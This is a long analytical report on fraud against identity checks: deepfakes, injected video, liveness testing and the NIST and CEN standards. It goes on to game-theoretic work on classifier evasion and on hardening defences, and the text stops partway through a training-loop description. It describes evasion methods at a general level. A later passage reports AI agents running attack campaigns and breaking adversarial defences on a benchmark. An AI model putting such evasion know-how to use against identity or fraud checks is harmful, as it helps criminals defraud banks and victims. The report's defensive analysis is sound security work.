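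Reading the passport's chip doesn't reveal a morphed photo. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chip can supply a facial image along with signed data that the bank can verify using the issuing country's public key. The signature proves that nobody has changed the photo since the passport was issued, but the morphing happens before then. The passport office can prevent it by taking the photograph itself.

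### How liveness detection does in independent tests

The best public evidence on liveness detection comes from the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which the US Department of Homeland Security ran in 2025 at a test facility in Maryland. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of six active systems met at least the department's minimum standard for stopping attacks, but only one of 12 passive systems did. Eight of the passive systems met the standard for accepting genuine users, so at least seven accepted enough genuine users but let through too many fakes.

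| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | under 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Unnamed active system | 0% | about 6% |

Paravision's passive system met the attack standard, but the other 11 passive systems failed it. A Paravision executive told Biometric Update that it is "simply no longer the case" that passive systems are weaker, which may be true of his company's product. The active and passive systems were also tested differently. According to the press release *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), real users went through the whole process with the active systems, while the passive systems analysed samples collected earlier.

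Identy.io describes itself as the only one of the 18 vendors whose system accepted no attacks. The department published the results without vendors' names, but Identy.io's system is probably the unnamed one in the table, which narrowly exceeded the 5% limit on rejecting genuine users. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that another company, Aware, also announced zero successful attacks, but Aware's claim covers only two classes of attack.

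An earlier round of testing, with 660 people and more than 1,200 presentation attacks, found even larger differences, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of attacks that used a screen or a printout, but the worst missed 88%. Active systems accepted between 41% and 94% of genuine users. Their error rate was 20% for people aged 46 and over and 9% for younger adults, so a bank that relied on one could turn away many older customers.

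Document checks did worse than liveness tests in RIVR. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of seven systems accepted too many fakes. One rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes, so it was at least three times as likely to accept a fake as a real licence. Changing the threshold on its score probably wouldn't have fixed this, because the system seems to have been measuring the wrong things.

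The systems did best at matching faces, where ten of 16 met all the minimum standards, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But Mobile ID World reports that the median system falsely matched people of similar demographics about 11 times as often as random pairs. This helps a fraudster who can choose among stolen identities.

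The liveness tests covered only presentation attacks. A product that accepted none of them could still accept injected video.

### What face-swapping tools can do

For a study that the World Economic Forum published in January 2026, researchers collected 17 face-swapping tools that people were discussing on darknet forums, Telegram and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five could swap faces in real time. Three of those could also send the altered video to a live identity check through a virtual camera, which is software that other programs treat as a real camera. Most of the other tools edited recorded video or ran on remote servers, which are usually too slow for a live conversation. Six of the 17 reproduced subtle expressions well, and only two had special methods for poor lighting. About 11 were intended for entertainment and social media.

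These findings come entirely from the tools' documentation and websites. The researchers didn't test whether any of the 17 tools could pass an identity check. Makers may exaggerate what their tools can do, or leave out uses that would attract the police. The study's summary nevertheless describes some of the tools as "capable of undermining digital KYC", which documentation alone can't establish.

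The researchers also examined eight tools for injecting video, five of which cost between about $10 and $3,000. Only three could carry live video. Most struggled to keep the picture in time with random prompts, and one had partial success. Some could get past browser-based checks but generally failed against apps that also checked the phone for tampering. The researchers concluded that most of the eight seemed unable to beat modern checks reliably. They mentioned some testing but gave no success rates.

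The tools have probably improved since April 2025. The study predicted more realistic face swaps and more injection attacks over the following 12 to 15 months.

Some vendors describe a much worse situation. *Enterprise Fraud & Compliance Alert*, from the deepfake detection vendor DuckDuckGoose, reports success rates "nearing 98%" for getting past biometric checks. Such a rate depends on the attack and the product. It is believable for the worst systems, given that one missed 88% of simple attacks, but four others in the same test missed none.

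Other vendors report growth in attacks without giving the starting number. iProov's *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026) reports a 741% annual increase on Apple devices, which could mean a rise from 10 attacks to 84. Entrust reports that injection attacks are growing by roughly 40% a year, yet describes its chart as showing a jump in late 2023–24 followed by a level period. Readers can also easily confuse attempts with successes. Lim's *Finance companies fight back against AI deepfakes* (2025) reports that over 70% of new enrolment attempts at some firms were fake, but firms can count only the fakes they catch.

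### From 8,065 attempts to actual losses

Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026) reports 8,065 attempts to use AI-generated photos to pass one unnamed financial institution's checks on loan applicants between January and August 2025. The security company helped the institution identify the attempts, which involved 5,702 fraudulent accounts and 88 devices, or about 92 attempts per device.

Group-IB's dates for the attempts are inconsistent, because it says 1,618 "of those attempts" took place between September and December 2024, before the stated period began. If the total includes them, only 6,447 attempts date from 2025. The device count does fit the stated period, because the monthly figures in Group-IB's chart of new devices add up to 88 for January to August 2025. Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* repeats the 8,065 figure without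 mentioning the inconsistency. It also calls all the attempts injection attacks, while Group-IB's account of the case mentions only deepfake photos.

Group-IB, which sells fraud detection, credits rules it introduced in late November 2024 with preventing the attacks from growing. The number of new devices fell from 64 in November to two in December, but attempts averaged about 400 a month in the last four months of 2024 and at least 800 a month in 2025. The fraudsters apparently made more attempts from each new device or kept using old ones.

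None of these figures measures financial losses. In an earlier case, Group-IB found over 1,100 attempts to fool an Indonesian lender's face check with victims' ID photos, in which fraudsters had altered details such as the hair and clothes. From this it estimated losses of $138.5 million across Indonesia in three months. It applied the lender's fraud rate of 0.05% to the economically active population of 166.2 million, which gives 83,100 cases, and assumed an average loan of $5,000. Multiplying the cases by the average loan gives $415.5 million, exactly three times the published estimate. Both figures depend on the assumptions that the whole economically active population faces the same fraud rate as one lender's customers and that every fraudulent application results in a loan.

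Court cases give smaller but firmer figures. The U.S. Department of Justice announced a sentence of three and a half years for a Kentucky woman who had opened accounts at Florida credit unions in other people's names. She took out loans in two victims' names and spent more than $38,000 of the money, and she caused another $35,000 in losses through accounts at other banks. Her forged licences combined the victims' details with her own photo, so she didn't need a synthetic face, and even a perfect liveness test and face match would have accepted her.

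eSecurity Planet's *Operator of AI Fake ID Platform Pleads Guilty* covers a case with a closer link to AI. The operator of a site for AI-generated identity documents agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds. That is what the operator earned, and the losses from using the documents could be much larger or smaller.

### Detectors of synthetic media

A deepfake detector is a classifier trained on genuine and synthetic pictures. It may detect seams around a swapped face, flicker between frames, shadows that don't change with the lighting, or lips out of sync with the voice. The World Economic Forum recommends that the bank score the video it receives rather than the preview on the applicant's phone, because compression tends to make seams and flicker more obvious.

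An attacker can evade the detector by making small changes to the finished fake, working them out on a substitute model if the real detector is hidden. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which such attacks worked both with full knowledge of the detector and without it. Printing ruined the finest changes in Sharif and colleagues' experiments with glasses. Injected video doesn't have to be printed, but compression can still destroy such changes.

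A fake from a newer generator can also get past a detector. The detector learned the flaws of the generators in its training data, and developers of new generators work to remove those flaws because viewers notice them too. For example, a detector that looked for missing facial expressions would do well against most of the 17 tools in the World Economic Forum's study but worse against the six that reproduced expressions well. A detector's measured accuracy therefore applies only to the kinds of fakes in the test. Retraining the detector requires examples from the new generator, and Group-IB lists the shortage of varied, high-quality examples as one of the main obstacles to better detection.

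Retraining would stop helping altogether if a generator's video ever measured the same as a camera's, so some companies check the camera as well.

### Checking the camera instead of the picture

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues at the company Verigram built a classifier that detects virtual cameras without analyzing the video. A web page asks the camera to change its settings, sometimes to strange values such as a frame 11 or 10,001 pixels high, and records whether the change happened and how long it took. A physical camera usually needs time to adjust its hardware, whereas a virtual camera can respond almost immediately. In one pair of sessions, the real camera took more than 50 times as long as the virtual one on four of six requests.

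The researchers collected 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, and used a fifth of them for the final test. The results show a steep trade-off:

| Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are attacks. At the most lenient setting, the classifier would flag 90 of them along with about 1,445 genuine users, so 94% of its alarms would be false. A bank could reasonably respond to an alarm with a further check, but not by rejecting the user. The researchers recommend using the classifier as one layer among several, and report noticeably better results with more training data.

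An adaptive attacker could program a virtual camera to respond more slowly. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could falsify the responses but think it would probably not be worth the effort. Adding a delay doesn't sound difficult, though imitating a particular camera's whole pattern would be harder. The method also can't detect video substituted after the camera stage.

Rantahalvari and colleagues tried a different signal, the small movements of a phone during a selfie. They recorded 375 genuine selfies by 30 people and trained classifiers to recognise normal movement. They then tested 35 simulated attacks. In six, the phone lay on a table or stood in a mount. In 11, someone held the phone in front of a fake on another screen. In the other 18, they shifted the time of a genuine selfie by 1.5 to 3 seconds.

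One classifier accepted 43.8% of the imitation attacks and rejected no genuine users. Another accepted 32.0% of the attacks and rejected 2.37% of genuine users. Both rejected every attack that used a stationary phone. If each imitation has equal weight in the 43.8%, the first classifier must have accepted about half of the handheld and time-shifted imitations.

Because the signal requires no effort from the user, even a moderate success rate could be useful. But everyone in the test sat down and used the same phone, and none of the attacks involved injection. A fraudster who holds a real phone and replaces only its video still produces normal movement. Rantahalvari and colleagues explicitly exclude that attack from their claims.

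Signed capture would provide stronger evidence. The camera's hardware uses a secret key to sign each picture as the sensor records it, much as device attestation signs a statement about a phone. If anyone changes a pixel afterwards, the signature no longer matches. Compression changes pixels too, so the trusted hardware has to do any compression before signing. To inject video, an attacker would have to extract the key or get control of the hardware before it signs.

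The camera would still sign a picture of a mask or a very good screen, so the bank would need liveness detection as well. It would also need another way to check people whose phones and webcams can't sign pictures.

### What the standards require

Temoshok and colleagues combine these approaches in the US guidelines, NIST SP 800-63A-4, which use SHALL for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations.

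| Threat | Required (SHALL) | Recommended (SHOULD) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake document | Accept at most 10% of fakes and reject at most 10% of genuine documents | Regular independent tests |
| Presentation attack | Accept under 7% of attacks in remote checks | |
| Injection | Look for signs such as a virtual camera, an emulator or a jailbroken phone | Authenticate the camera or use device attestation |
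| Synthetic media | Analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery | Look for traces of known generators, and have people review results |

For the face match, the guidelines allow at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons and one false rejection in 100. Providers must also test their media analysis on available fakes and record which kinds they used and how many the software missed. They must give these results on request to organisations that rely on the check, so a bank can find out whether a detector's accuracy figure covers fakes from current generators.

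Temoshok and colleagues require providers to counter injection with technical measures that make it more likely that the pictures come from a real camera. They set maximum error rates for checking documents and detecting presentation attacks but not for these measures, so a provider could comply with a virtual-camera detector that missed many attacks. They recommend, but do not require, stronger evidence from an authenticated camera or an attested device.

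Fraudsters who try repeatedly could also get through a system that meets the numerical limits. If 10% of fake documents and 7% of presentation attacks get through, and the two checks fail independently, 0.7% of combined attempts succeed. Someone who made 92 attempts, the average per device in Group-IB's 2025 case, would have a 48% chance of getting through at least once. Document and matching errors at the permitted limits would also reject about 11% of honest applicants, not counting errors in the liveness test.

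Europe has a separate standard for injection, CEN/TS 18099, which defines the attacks and sets out how laboratories should test defences against them. The standard has two levels of protection, "substantial" and "high", according to Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence's *2026 Injection Attack Detection Market Report & Buyer's Guide* (2026). The high level is one requirement for the strictest form of remote identity proofing under the EU's digital identity rules. Rantahalvari and colleagues note that a related European standard, ETSI TS 119 461, requires independent testing under CEN/TS 18099. ISO/IEC 25456, an international standard based on CEN/TS 18099, is still in draft.

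Two products can both advertise "Level 2" after passing tests of different difficulty, so buyers have to check which laboratory issued each certificate. At the laboratory iBeta, "Level 2" means the substantial level, which includes attacks with virtual webcams and emulators, and "Level 3" means the high level, which adds deeper changes to the phone's operating system. At another laboratory, Ingenium, "Level 2" already means high.

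## What evasion costs and how the arms race moves

Suppose a fraudster has a 0.7% chance of getting through an identity check, and a fake account is worth $500. The average attempt brings in $3.50, so the fraudster makes money if each attempt costs $1 but not if it costs $10. The bank can change those figures by altering its checks, and the fraudster can respond by changing methods, so the best choice for each depends on what the other does. Researchers have used game theory, the study of such choices, to work out when a classifier can stay accurate against people who respond to it.

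### A filter that expects the disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game in which the spammer and the filter each have gains and losses. In its experiments, the spammer gained 20 units for each spam message delivered and lost 1 for each word added to it, so the spammer would add at most 20 words. The filter gained 1 for each correct decision, lost 1 for each spam message it let through, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment, for each genuine message it blocked.

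The spammer goes first. For each message that an ordinary naive Bayes filter would block, the spammer works out the cheapest set of changes that would get it through, and makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth. The new filter then runs this calculation in reverse. When a message x′ arrives, it estimates how often spam would take that form after being disguised:

P(x′ | disguised spam) = Σ P(x | spam)

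The sum covers every original message x that the spammer would send as x′. Suppose a certain mixture of sales talk and innocent words makes up 0.1% of genuine mail and only 0.001% of undisguised spam. An ordinary filter would accept it. But if several common advertisements that together make up 2% of spam would all turn into this mixture when disguised with the least effort, the mixture is about 20 times as common in disguised spam as in genuine mail, so the new filter blocks it.

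Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 genuine messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With a penalty of 10 for blocking genuine mail, the results were:

| Spammer's method | Spam missed, ordinary filter | Spam missed, new filter |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not tested |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

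The new filter also blocked at most one genuine message in each test, compared with two for the ordinary filter. It did better because it is built on the assumption that a sensible spammer would always disguise obvious spam, so it treats a message that looks like obvious spam as probably genuine. This is also a weakness, because the rule, applied literally, would let through a spammer who didn't bother with a disguise. The filter was also given the spammer's exact method and the exact penalty for each change to a message, which no real filter has.

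Dalvi and colleagues then let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other, with the spammer adding words, and the filter's results swung between two levels without settling. The spammer adds the most innocent words available, which makes them common in spam. The retrained filter stops treating them as innocent, so the spammer switches to other words. The original words disappear from spam, look innocent again at the next retraining, and come back into use. Each retraining used only the latest round of mail, so the results might have swung less if the filter had kept older examples.

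The contest would settle if it reached a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists in a very simple version of the game, in which each disguise either costs one unit or is impossible. They did not determine whether one always exists in the general case.

### Publishing the rule first

A designer can choose a rule in advance that will still work after spammers have seen it and responded. Economists call this a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. Brückner and Scheffer, in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, applied it to spam, with the filter as leader and the spammer as follower. Assuming that the spammer can see the filter is cautious, because email companies don't publish their filters. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for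 Adversarial Learning Problems*, studied a version in which neither side sees the other's choice before moving.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, applied the leader-follower game to people who want a good decision from a school, employer or lender. One of their examples is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If a school used it to choose pupils, parents could buy an attic full of unread books. Hardt and colleagues call the players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f. Contestant starts with features x and picks new features y to maximise

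f(y) − c(x, y)

where f(y) is the value of the resulting decision and c(x, y) is the cost of the change. Jury wants the decision to match what the original x deserved.

Take a test with a pass mark of 10, which only people with a true score of at least 10 deserve to pass. Passing is worth 1, and raising the measured score costs 0.5 a point, so nobody will buy more than two points. Someone at 9 pays 0.5 and passes. Someone at 8 would pay 1 and break even, and we can assume they go ahead. Anyone at 8 or above therefore passes. Jury can respond by raising the mark by the two points that people are willing to buy:

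| True score | Pays at a mark of 10 | Result | Pays at a mark of 12 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | fails | 0 | fails |
| 8 | 1 | passes | 0 | fails |
| 9 | 0.5 | passes | 0 | fails |
| 10 | 0 | passes | 1 | passes |
| 11 | 0 | passes | 0.5 | passes |
| 12 | 0 | passes | 0 | passes |

A mark of 12 gets every decision right, but honest people at 10 and 11 now have to pay as well.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a shifted threshold of this kind also works with many features, as long as the cost of a change depends only on the prices of the old and new states. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Jury can then rank everyone by how expensive their features would be to acquire, and only has to learn the right cut-off from labelled examples. They also showed that for arbitrary costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient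 method that always works.

They also tested the approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The approach beat a standard classifier even when their estimates of the spammers' costs were quite inaccurate and there was little gaming. But they simulated the gaming using an assumed cost for each change, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would respond.

Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust defence and see published rules as a possible alternative, though they accept that some classifiers may still need secrecy to work well.

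### What honest people pay

The usual aim in this research is to make the classifier as accurate as possible after people have responded. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, also counted what the rule costs the people it should accept. They define its social burden as the average, over everyone who deserves to pass, of the lowest cost at which that person could pass. For the six people in the example, three of whom deserve to pass, the figures are:

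| Pass mark | Wrong decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 13 | 1 | 1.00 |

A mark of 13 is worse than 12 on both measures, because the person at 10 would have to spend 1.5 to reach it and gives up. Between 10 and 12, the operator can gain accuracy only by increasing the burden. Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off holds generally when people must spend more to look more deserving and nothing to look less so. They argue that most operators should choose a point between the two extremes. The right choice depends on how serious a mistake would be. A bank might accept a high burden that would be unreasonable for a website's comment form.

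Milli and colleagues give the example of creditworthy Americans who open extra credit lines just to raise their credit scores, which takes effort but gives the lender no new information. They also found that the burden of such effort can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap between groups grows as an institution makes its rule more accurate.

### When cheats pay less

Raising the mark to 12 worked because everyone had to spend the same amount to gain a point. Professional cheats often spend less than honest people, because they can spread the cost of a tool over thousands of attempts. A CAPTCHA takes an honest visitor half a minute, for instance, but a bot's owner can get past it for half a cent at most.

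Suppose cheats pay only 0.25 a point, so they will buy up to four points, while honest people will still buy at most two. The cheats' true scores are 7, 8 and 9, and the honest people's are 10, 11 and 12.

| Pass mark | Cheats who pass | Honest people who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 and 9 | none |
| 13 | 9 | 10 |
| 14 | none | 10 and 11 |

No cutoff gets every decision right. The operator can't set a separate one for cheats because it needs the test to identify them.

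Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, studied this problem for social groups that each have both deserving and undeserving members. Their example is the SAT, the American college admissions test, where richer families can more easily afford coaching and repeat attempts. They proved that if one group can raise its scores more easily, the operator's best single rule admits some undeserving members of that group and excludes some deserving members of the other. Even an operator who knows exactly how hard it is for each group to raise its scores can't reach the near-perfect accuracy that Hardt and colleagues promised.

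Subsidising the group that pays more can backfire. Suppose richer applicants pay 0.25 to raise their score by a point and poorer ones pay 0.5. The college sets the pass mark at 12, because it mainly wants to avoid rejecting good applicants. If a subsidy lowers the poorer applicants' price to 0.25, the college can raise the mark to 14 and get every decision right. But a poorer applicant with a true score of 12, who used to pass without paying, now has to pay 0.5, and one with a true score of 10 still pays 1. Richer applicants with those scores each pay 0.5 more than before. The college gains, but no applicant in either group is better off. Hu and colleagues proved that such cases exist, though they also found that subsidies can reduce the unfairness in other cases.

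### Gaming and improving

So far, the operator has been unable to tell from a higher score whether the person has improved. For example, a student can raise a grade by copying homework or by learning the subject. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when a rule can make useful effort, such as learning, the better choice.

Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to a student's exam mark and 1 point to the homework mark, while an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark and none to the exam mark. If the final grade weights the exam by e and the homework by h, an hour of study adds 2e + h to the grade and an hour of copying adds 3h. Studying therefore raises the grade more only if the exam counts for more than the homework (e > h). A teacher who can measure only homework can't make studying the better choice, whatever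 the pass mark.

Judging people repeatedly can also help. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a model in which real improvement carries over to later rounds but gaming doesn't. If gaming takes 0.5 units of effort each year and improvement takes 1.5 units once, improvement takes less total effort from the fourth year on.

Most evaders can't choose to become what the classifier accepts. A slug can't become a coin, and a 12-year-old has to wait to turn 13. But when a filter judges senders by their record, a spammer has to send acceptable mail for a while to build a good one, and during that time the filter's operators get the behaviour they want.

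### How real attackers behave

All these models assume that evaders find the best response to a rule. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) looked for evidence of what attackers actually do in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. It found no incident in which anyone had used adversarial examples or gradients.

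The researchers then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the others and found simple tricks that attackers have known for decades.

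That sample can't rule out more sophisticated attacks, because it included only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. The detector would misclassify a page designed to get well past the decision boundary with high confidence. But the sample does show that old methods could still cause trouble for a modern detector.

The researchers also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past detectors that they couldn't see inside, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied entirely on what they knew about phishing. Of the top four teams, the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winner submitted last. A criminal might prefer the faster method, since saving time may matter more than avoiding 288 extra queries.

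Academic papers seldom measure that time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave a cost in money, which covered only expenses, and none counted the attacker's labour.

The title of their paper overstates the evidence. On their conference poster, the researchers write that "maybe real attackers do compute gradients" but that they can't prove it yet, and they call for better forensic methods. An attack that used gradients might leave behind only an odd-looking file, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

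Attackers can do without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one, much as the genetic search did with malicious PDFs. But attacks that take little effort don't always achieve much. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested 12 attacks on phishing detectors. Realistic ones reduced detection by 3% to 10%, and some detectors were immune to the most realistic attacks.

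### Why many companies don't prepare

Practitioners have shown little interest in defending their classifiers against adversarial examples. When researchers asked practitioners whether they secured their machine-learning systems, some replied, "Why do so?" *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, cites a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to making their models harder to fool.

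Raff and colleagues think this is usually reasonable, and give a simple calculation. Suppose a normal classifier has accuracy A, and a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, all of which succeed. A hardened classifier resists the attacks but loses accuracy z on everything. If every error costs the same, hardening breaks even when

z = p × A

If an ordinary classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a hardened classifier's accuracy can fall by only 0.95 percentage points, to 94.05%, before it does worse overall. This calculation leaves out the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can easily be 100 to 1,000 times as high for a hardened model.

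If each successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary error, Raff and colleagues' formula allows a loss of 8.7 points instead of 0.95. They acknowledge that the difference in damage can be far larger than tenfold, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country where the bank can't recover it. Their advice therefore suits product recommendations better than identity checks at a bank.

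They also reviewed eight well-known "real-world" attacks and found that many were academic demonstrations, or that a criminal would have had an easier way to get the same result. In one of the more realistic cases, outsiders took apart an antivirus product from Cylance, found text that it associated with trusted programs, and added that text to malicious files. Raff and colleagues call this a rediscovery of the good-word attack on spam filters.

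### AI and the price of skill

Apruzzese and colleagues quote a comment that may explain why criminals had ignored the academic methods. According to the comment, building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common mark takes much more work than calculating an adversarial example. AI models that write text and code can now do much of the work of building such a tool.

The clearest change is in the labour an attack requires. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2023 IBM test in which a language model wrote a phishing email in about five minutes, while a human team took 16 hours. The two emails got a similar share of clicks. At $50 an hour, the labour would cost about $4 instead of $800. The book concludes that large models change attackers' economics more than their techniques.

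*AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) reports that criminals mostly trade prompts, tools and access to existing models to commit familiar kinds of fraud on a larger scale. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) describes a subscription service, priced at $600 to $1,500, that writes a different message for each victim. This leaves much less evidence for a filter that looks for many copies of the same message.

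The growth figures are less informative. The 1,380% increase means nearly 15 times as many attacks, but SC Media doesn't give the starting number and got the figure from another news site. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, reports that attacks using AI nearly doubled in a year. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks. Neither figure shows how many attacks got past a classifier, or how many would have failed without AI.

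AI agents can also run whole attack campaigns autonomously, and a study covered in *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) found criminals using them this way. The best public test of agents on evasion specifically is *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether they could break published defences against adversarial examples, a job that normally takes a specialist. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. An agent with a stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the research defences. Those results date from March 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since, so today's agents could probably break many more.

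There is still no public case of a criminal using gradients to get past a deployed detector. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of one, but it relies on the earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues. The nearest known equivalent is the $6,000 kit that rewrites scam emails until filters accept them.

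If AI halves the price per point for everyone in the pass-mark example, from 0.5 to 0.25, people will buy four points instead of two, and the most accurate pass mark will rise from 12 to 14. Honest people with scores between 12 and 14, who used to pass without buying points, will now have to buy some. If AI halves the price only for cheats, every pass mark will produce some wrong decisions. If points become free, the operator can no longer learn anything from the score and has to measure something else.

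### Settling, escalating and moving elsewhere

The arms race can stop while some evasion continues. The operator stops improving the classifier when the next improvement would cost more than the fraud it prevents. Many Japanese vending machine owners reached that point when they put off the refit for the 2021 coin. Evaders stop when an average attempt costs more than it earns, so even an imperfect classifier can deter them.

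The operator also benefits if the evaders stay the same. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies an operator who doesn't know people's costs but repeatedly adjusts the rule after seeing how they respond. If the same kinds of people keep coming, the rule can approach the best one the operator could have published at the start. Spam is less predictable because new tools and new groups keep changing the costs.

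Escalation is more likely when both sides can respond quickly and at little expense, and a lot of money is at stake. A spammer can reword a message in seconds and an operator can retrain a filter overnight, so neither has much reason to stop. Changing a coin's metal takes years and affects millions of machines, so each step in that contest is slow and expensive.

Evaders can also leave the classifier alone and find another way in. Their cost is that of the cheapest route:

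cost of attack = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Suppose a fraudster can get a bank account for $40 with injected video, for $15 with a forged document, or for $5 by paying somebody to open one in their own name. If the bank makes injection ten times as expensive, the fraudster still pays $5. If it blocks the $5 route, the price rises only to $15. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) finds that making a phishing detector's features harder to change likewise improves security only if it removes the easy routes. Near-perfect accuracy on test data doesn't help if one easy change is enough to get a page through.

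Raff and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to change a patient's cancer diagnosis. Researchers have shown that small alterations to a medical scan can fool a classifier, but a person with enough access to alter the scan could more easily edit the medical record. Malware authors similarly use ready-made "packing" software to hide a program's contents, which is easier than calculating an adversarial example.

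A defense can also displace harm to another target. Suppose two banks each lose $1 million a year to the same fraudsters, and one installs a check that makes its accounts unprofitable to attack. If the fraudsters then steal an extra $500,000 a year from the other bank, the first bank saves $1 million but total losses fall by only $500,000. The first bank's own figures would make the check look twice as effective as it was.

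## Defences that harden the classifier

Many of the evasions described so far relied on an easy change that the classifier's designers had not planned for, such as inserting a page into a malicious PDF. Hardening a classifier means modifying it so that evaders have to make larger or more difficult changes. Researchers usually measure the result as robust accuracy, the share of inputs the classifier gets right when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit. Most hardening methods lower ordinary accuracy, the share it gets right when nobody alters the inputs.

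### Retraining on simulated attacks

An operator can simulate an attacker, collect the inputs that get through and train on them. When Dalvi and colleagues tried this in 2004, using only the latest round of mail each time, their filter never stabilised. In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen keep every disguised message the simulation has produced. Their program trains a filter, finds the best disguise for each spam message against that filter, adds any new disguises to the training data and trains again. It stops when the simulated attacker produces no new disguises, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in their experiments.

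By then the training data contain the attacker's best response to the final filter, so the filter's training loss is an upper limit on the loss this attacker can cause on the same mail. This limit may not hold if a real spammer finds better disguises than those in the simulation, or if the operator discards old disguises to keep the data balanced.

On a public collection of emails from the company Enron, with 2,000 word features, the retrained filters did about equally well however easy the disguises were to make. Ordinary filters did far worse when disguises were easy to make. Retraining did not significantly reduce accuracy on unaltered mail. But the test used the same kind of simulated attacks as the training. In a separate test based on the behaviour of people who had tried to get ten spam emails past a filter, the human attackers were much less effective than the simulated ones, so a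 simulation can also overstate the threat.

Retraining made the PDF detector Hidost reject many harmless files. According to slides Evans presented in 2017, one round of retraining on the files evolved by the genetic search made it reject 30% of the harmless files in one collection and 78% in another. A second round raised the figures to 53% and 85%. The evolved files contained pieces of harmless ones, so the detector probably learned to block features they shared with ordinary documents.

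### Adversarial training

Nobody can collect every possible small change to a photograph, so adversarial training computes new ones throughout training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal as a single formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, x is a training image, y is its correct label and δ is a change to the image. S is the set of allowed changes, such as those that alter no pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The loss L is high when the model is wrong, and E means the average over the training images. In the inner part, the attacker finds the allowed change that raises the loss the most, and in the outer part, the defender chooses parameters that keep the average of these worst losses low.

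They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as frogs and trucks. The training loop ran as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and shift each one to a random point within the limit.
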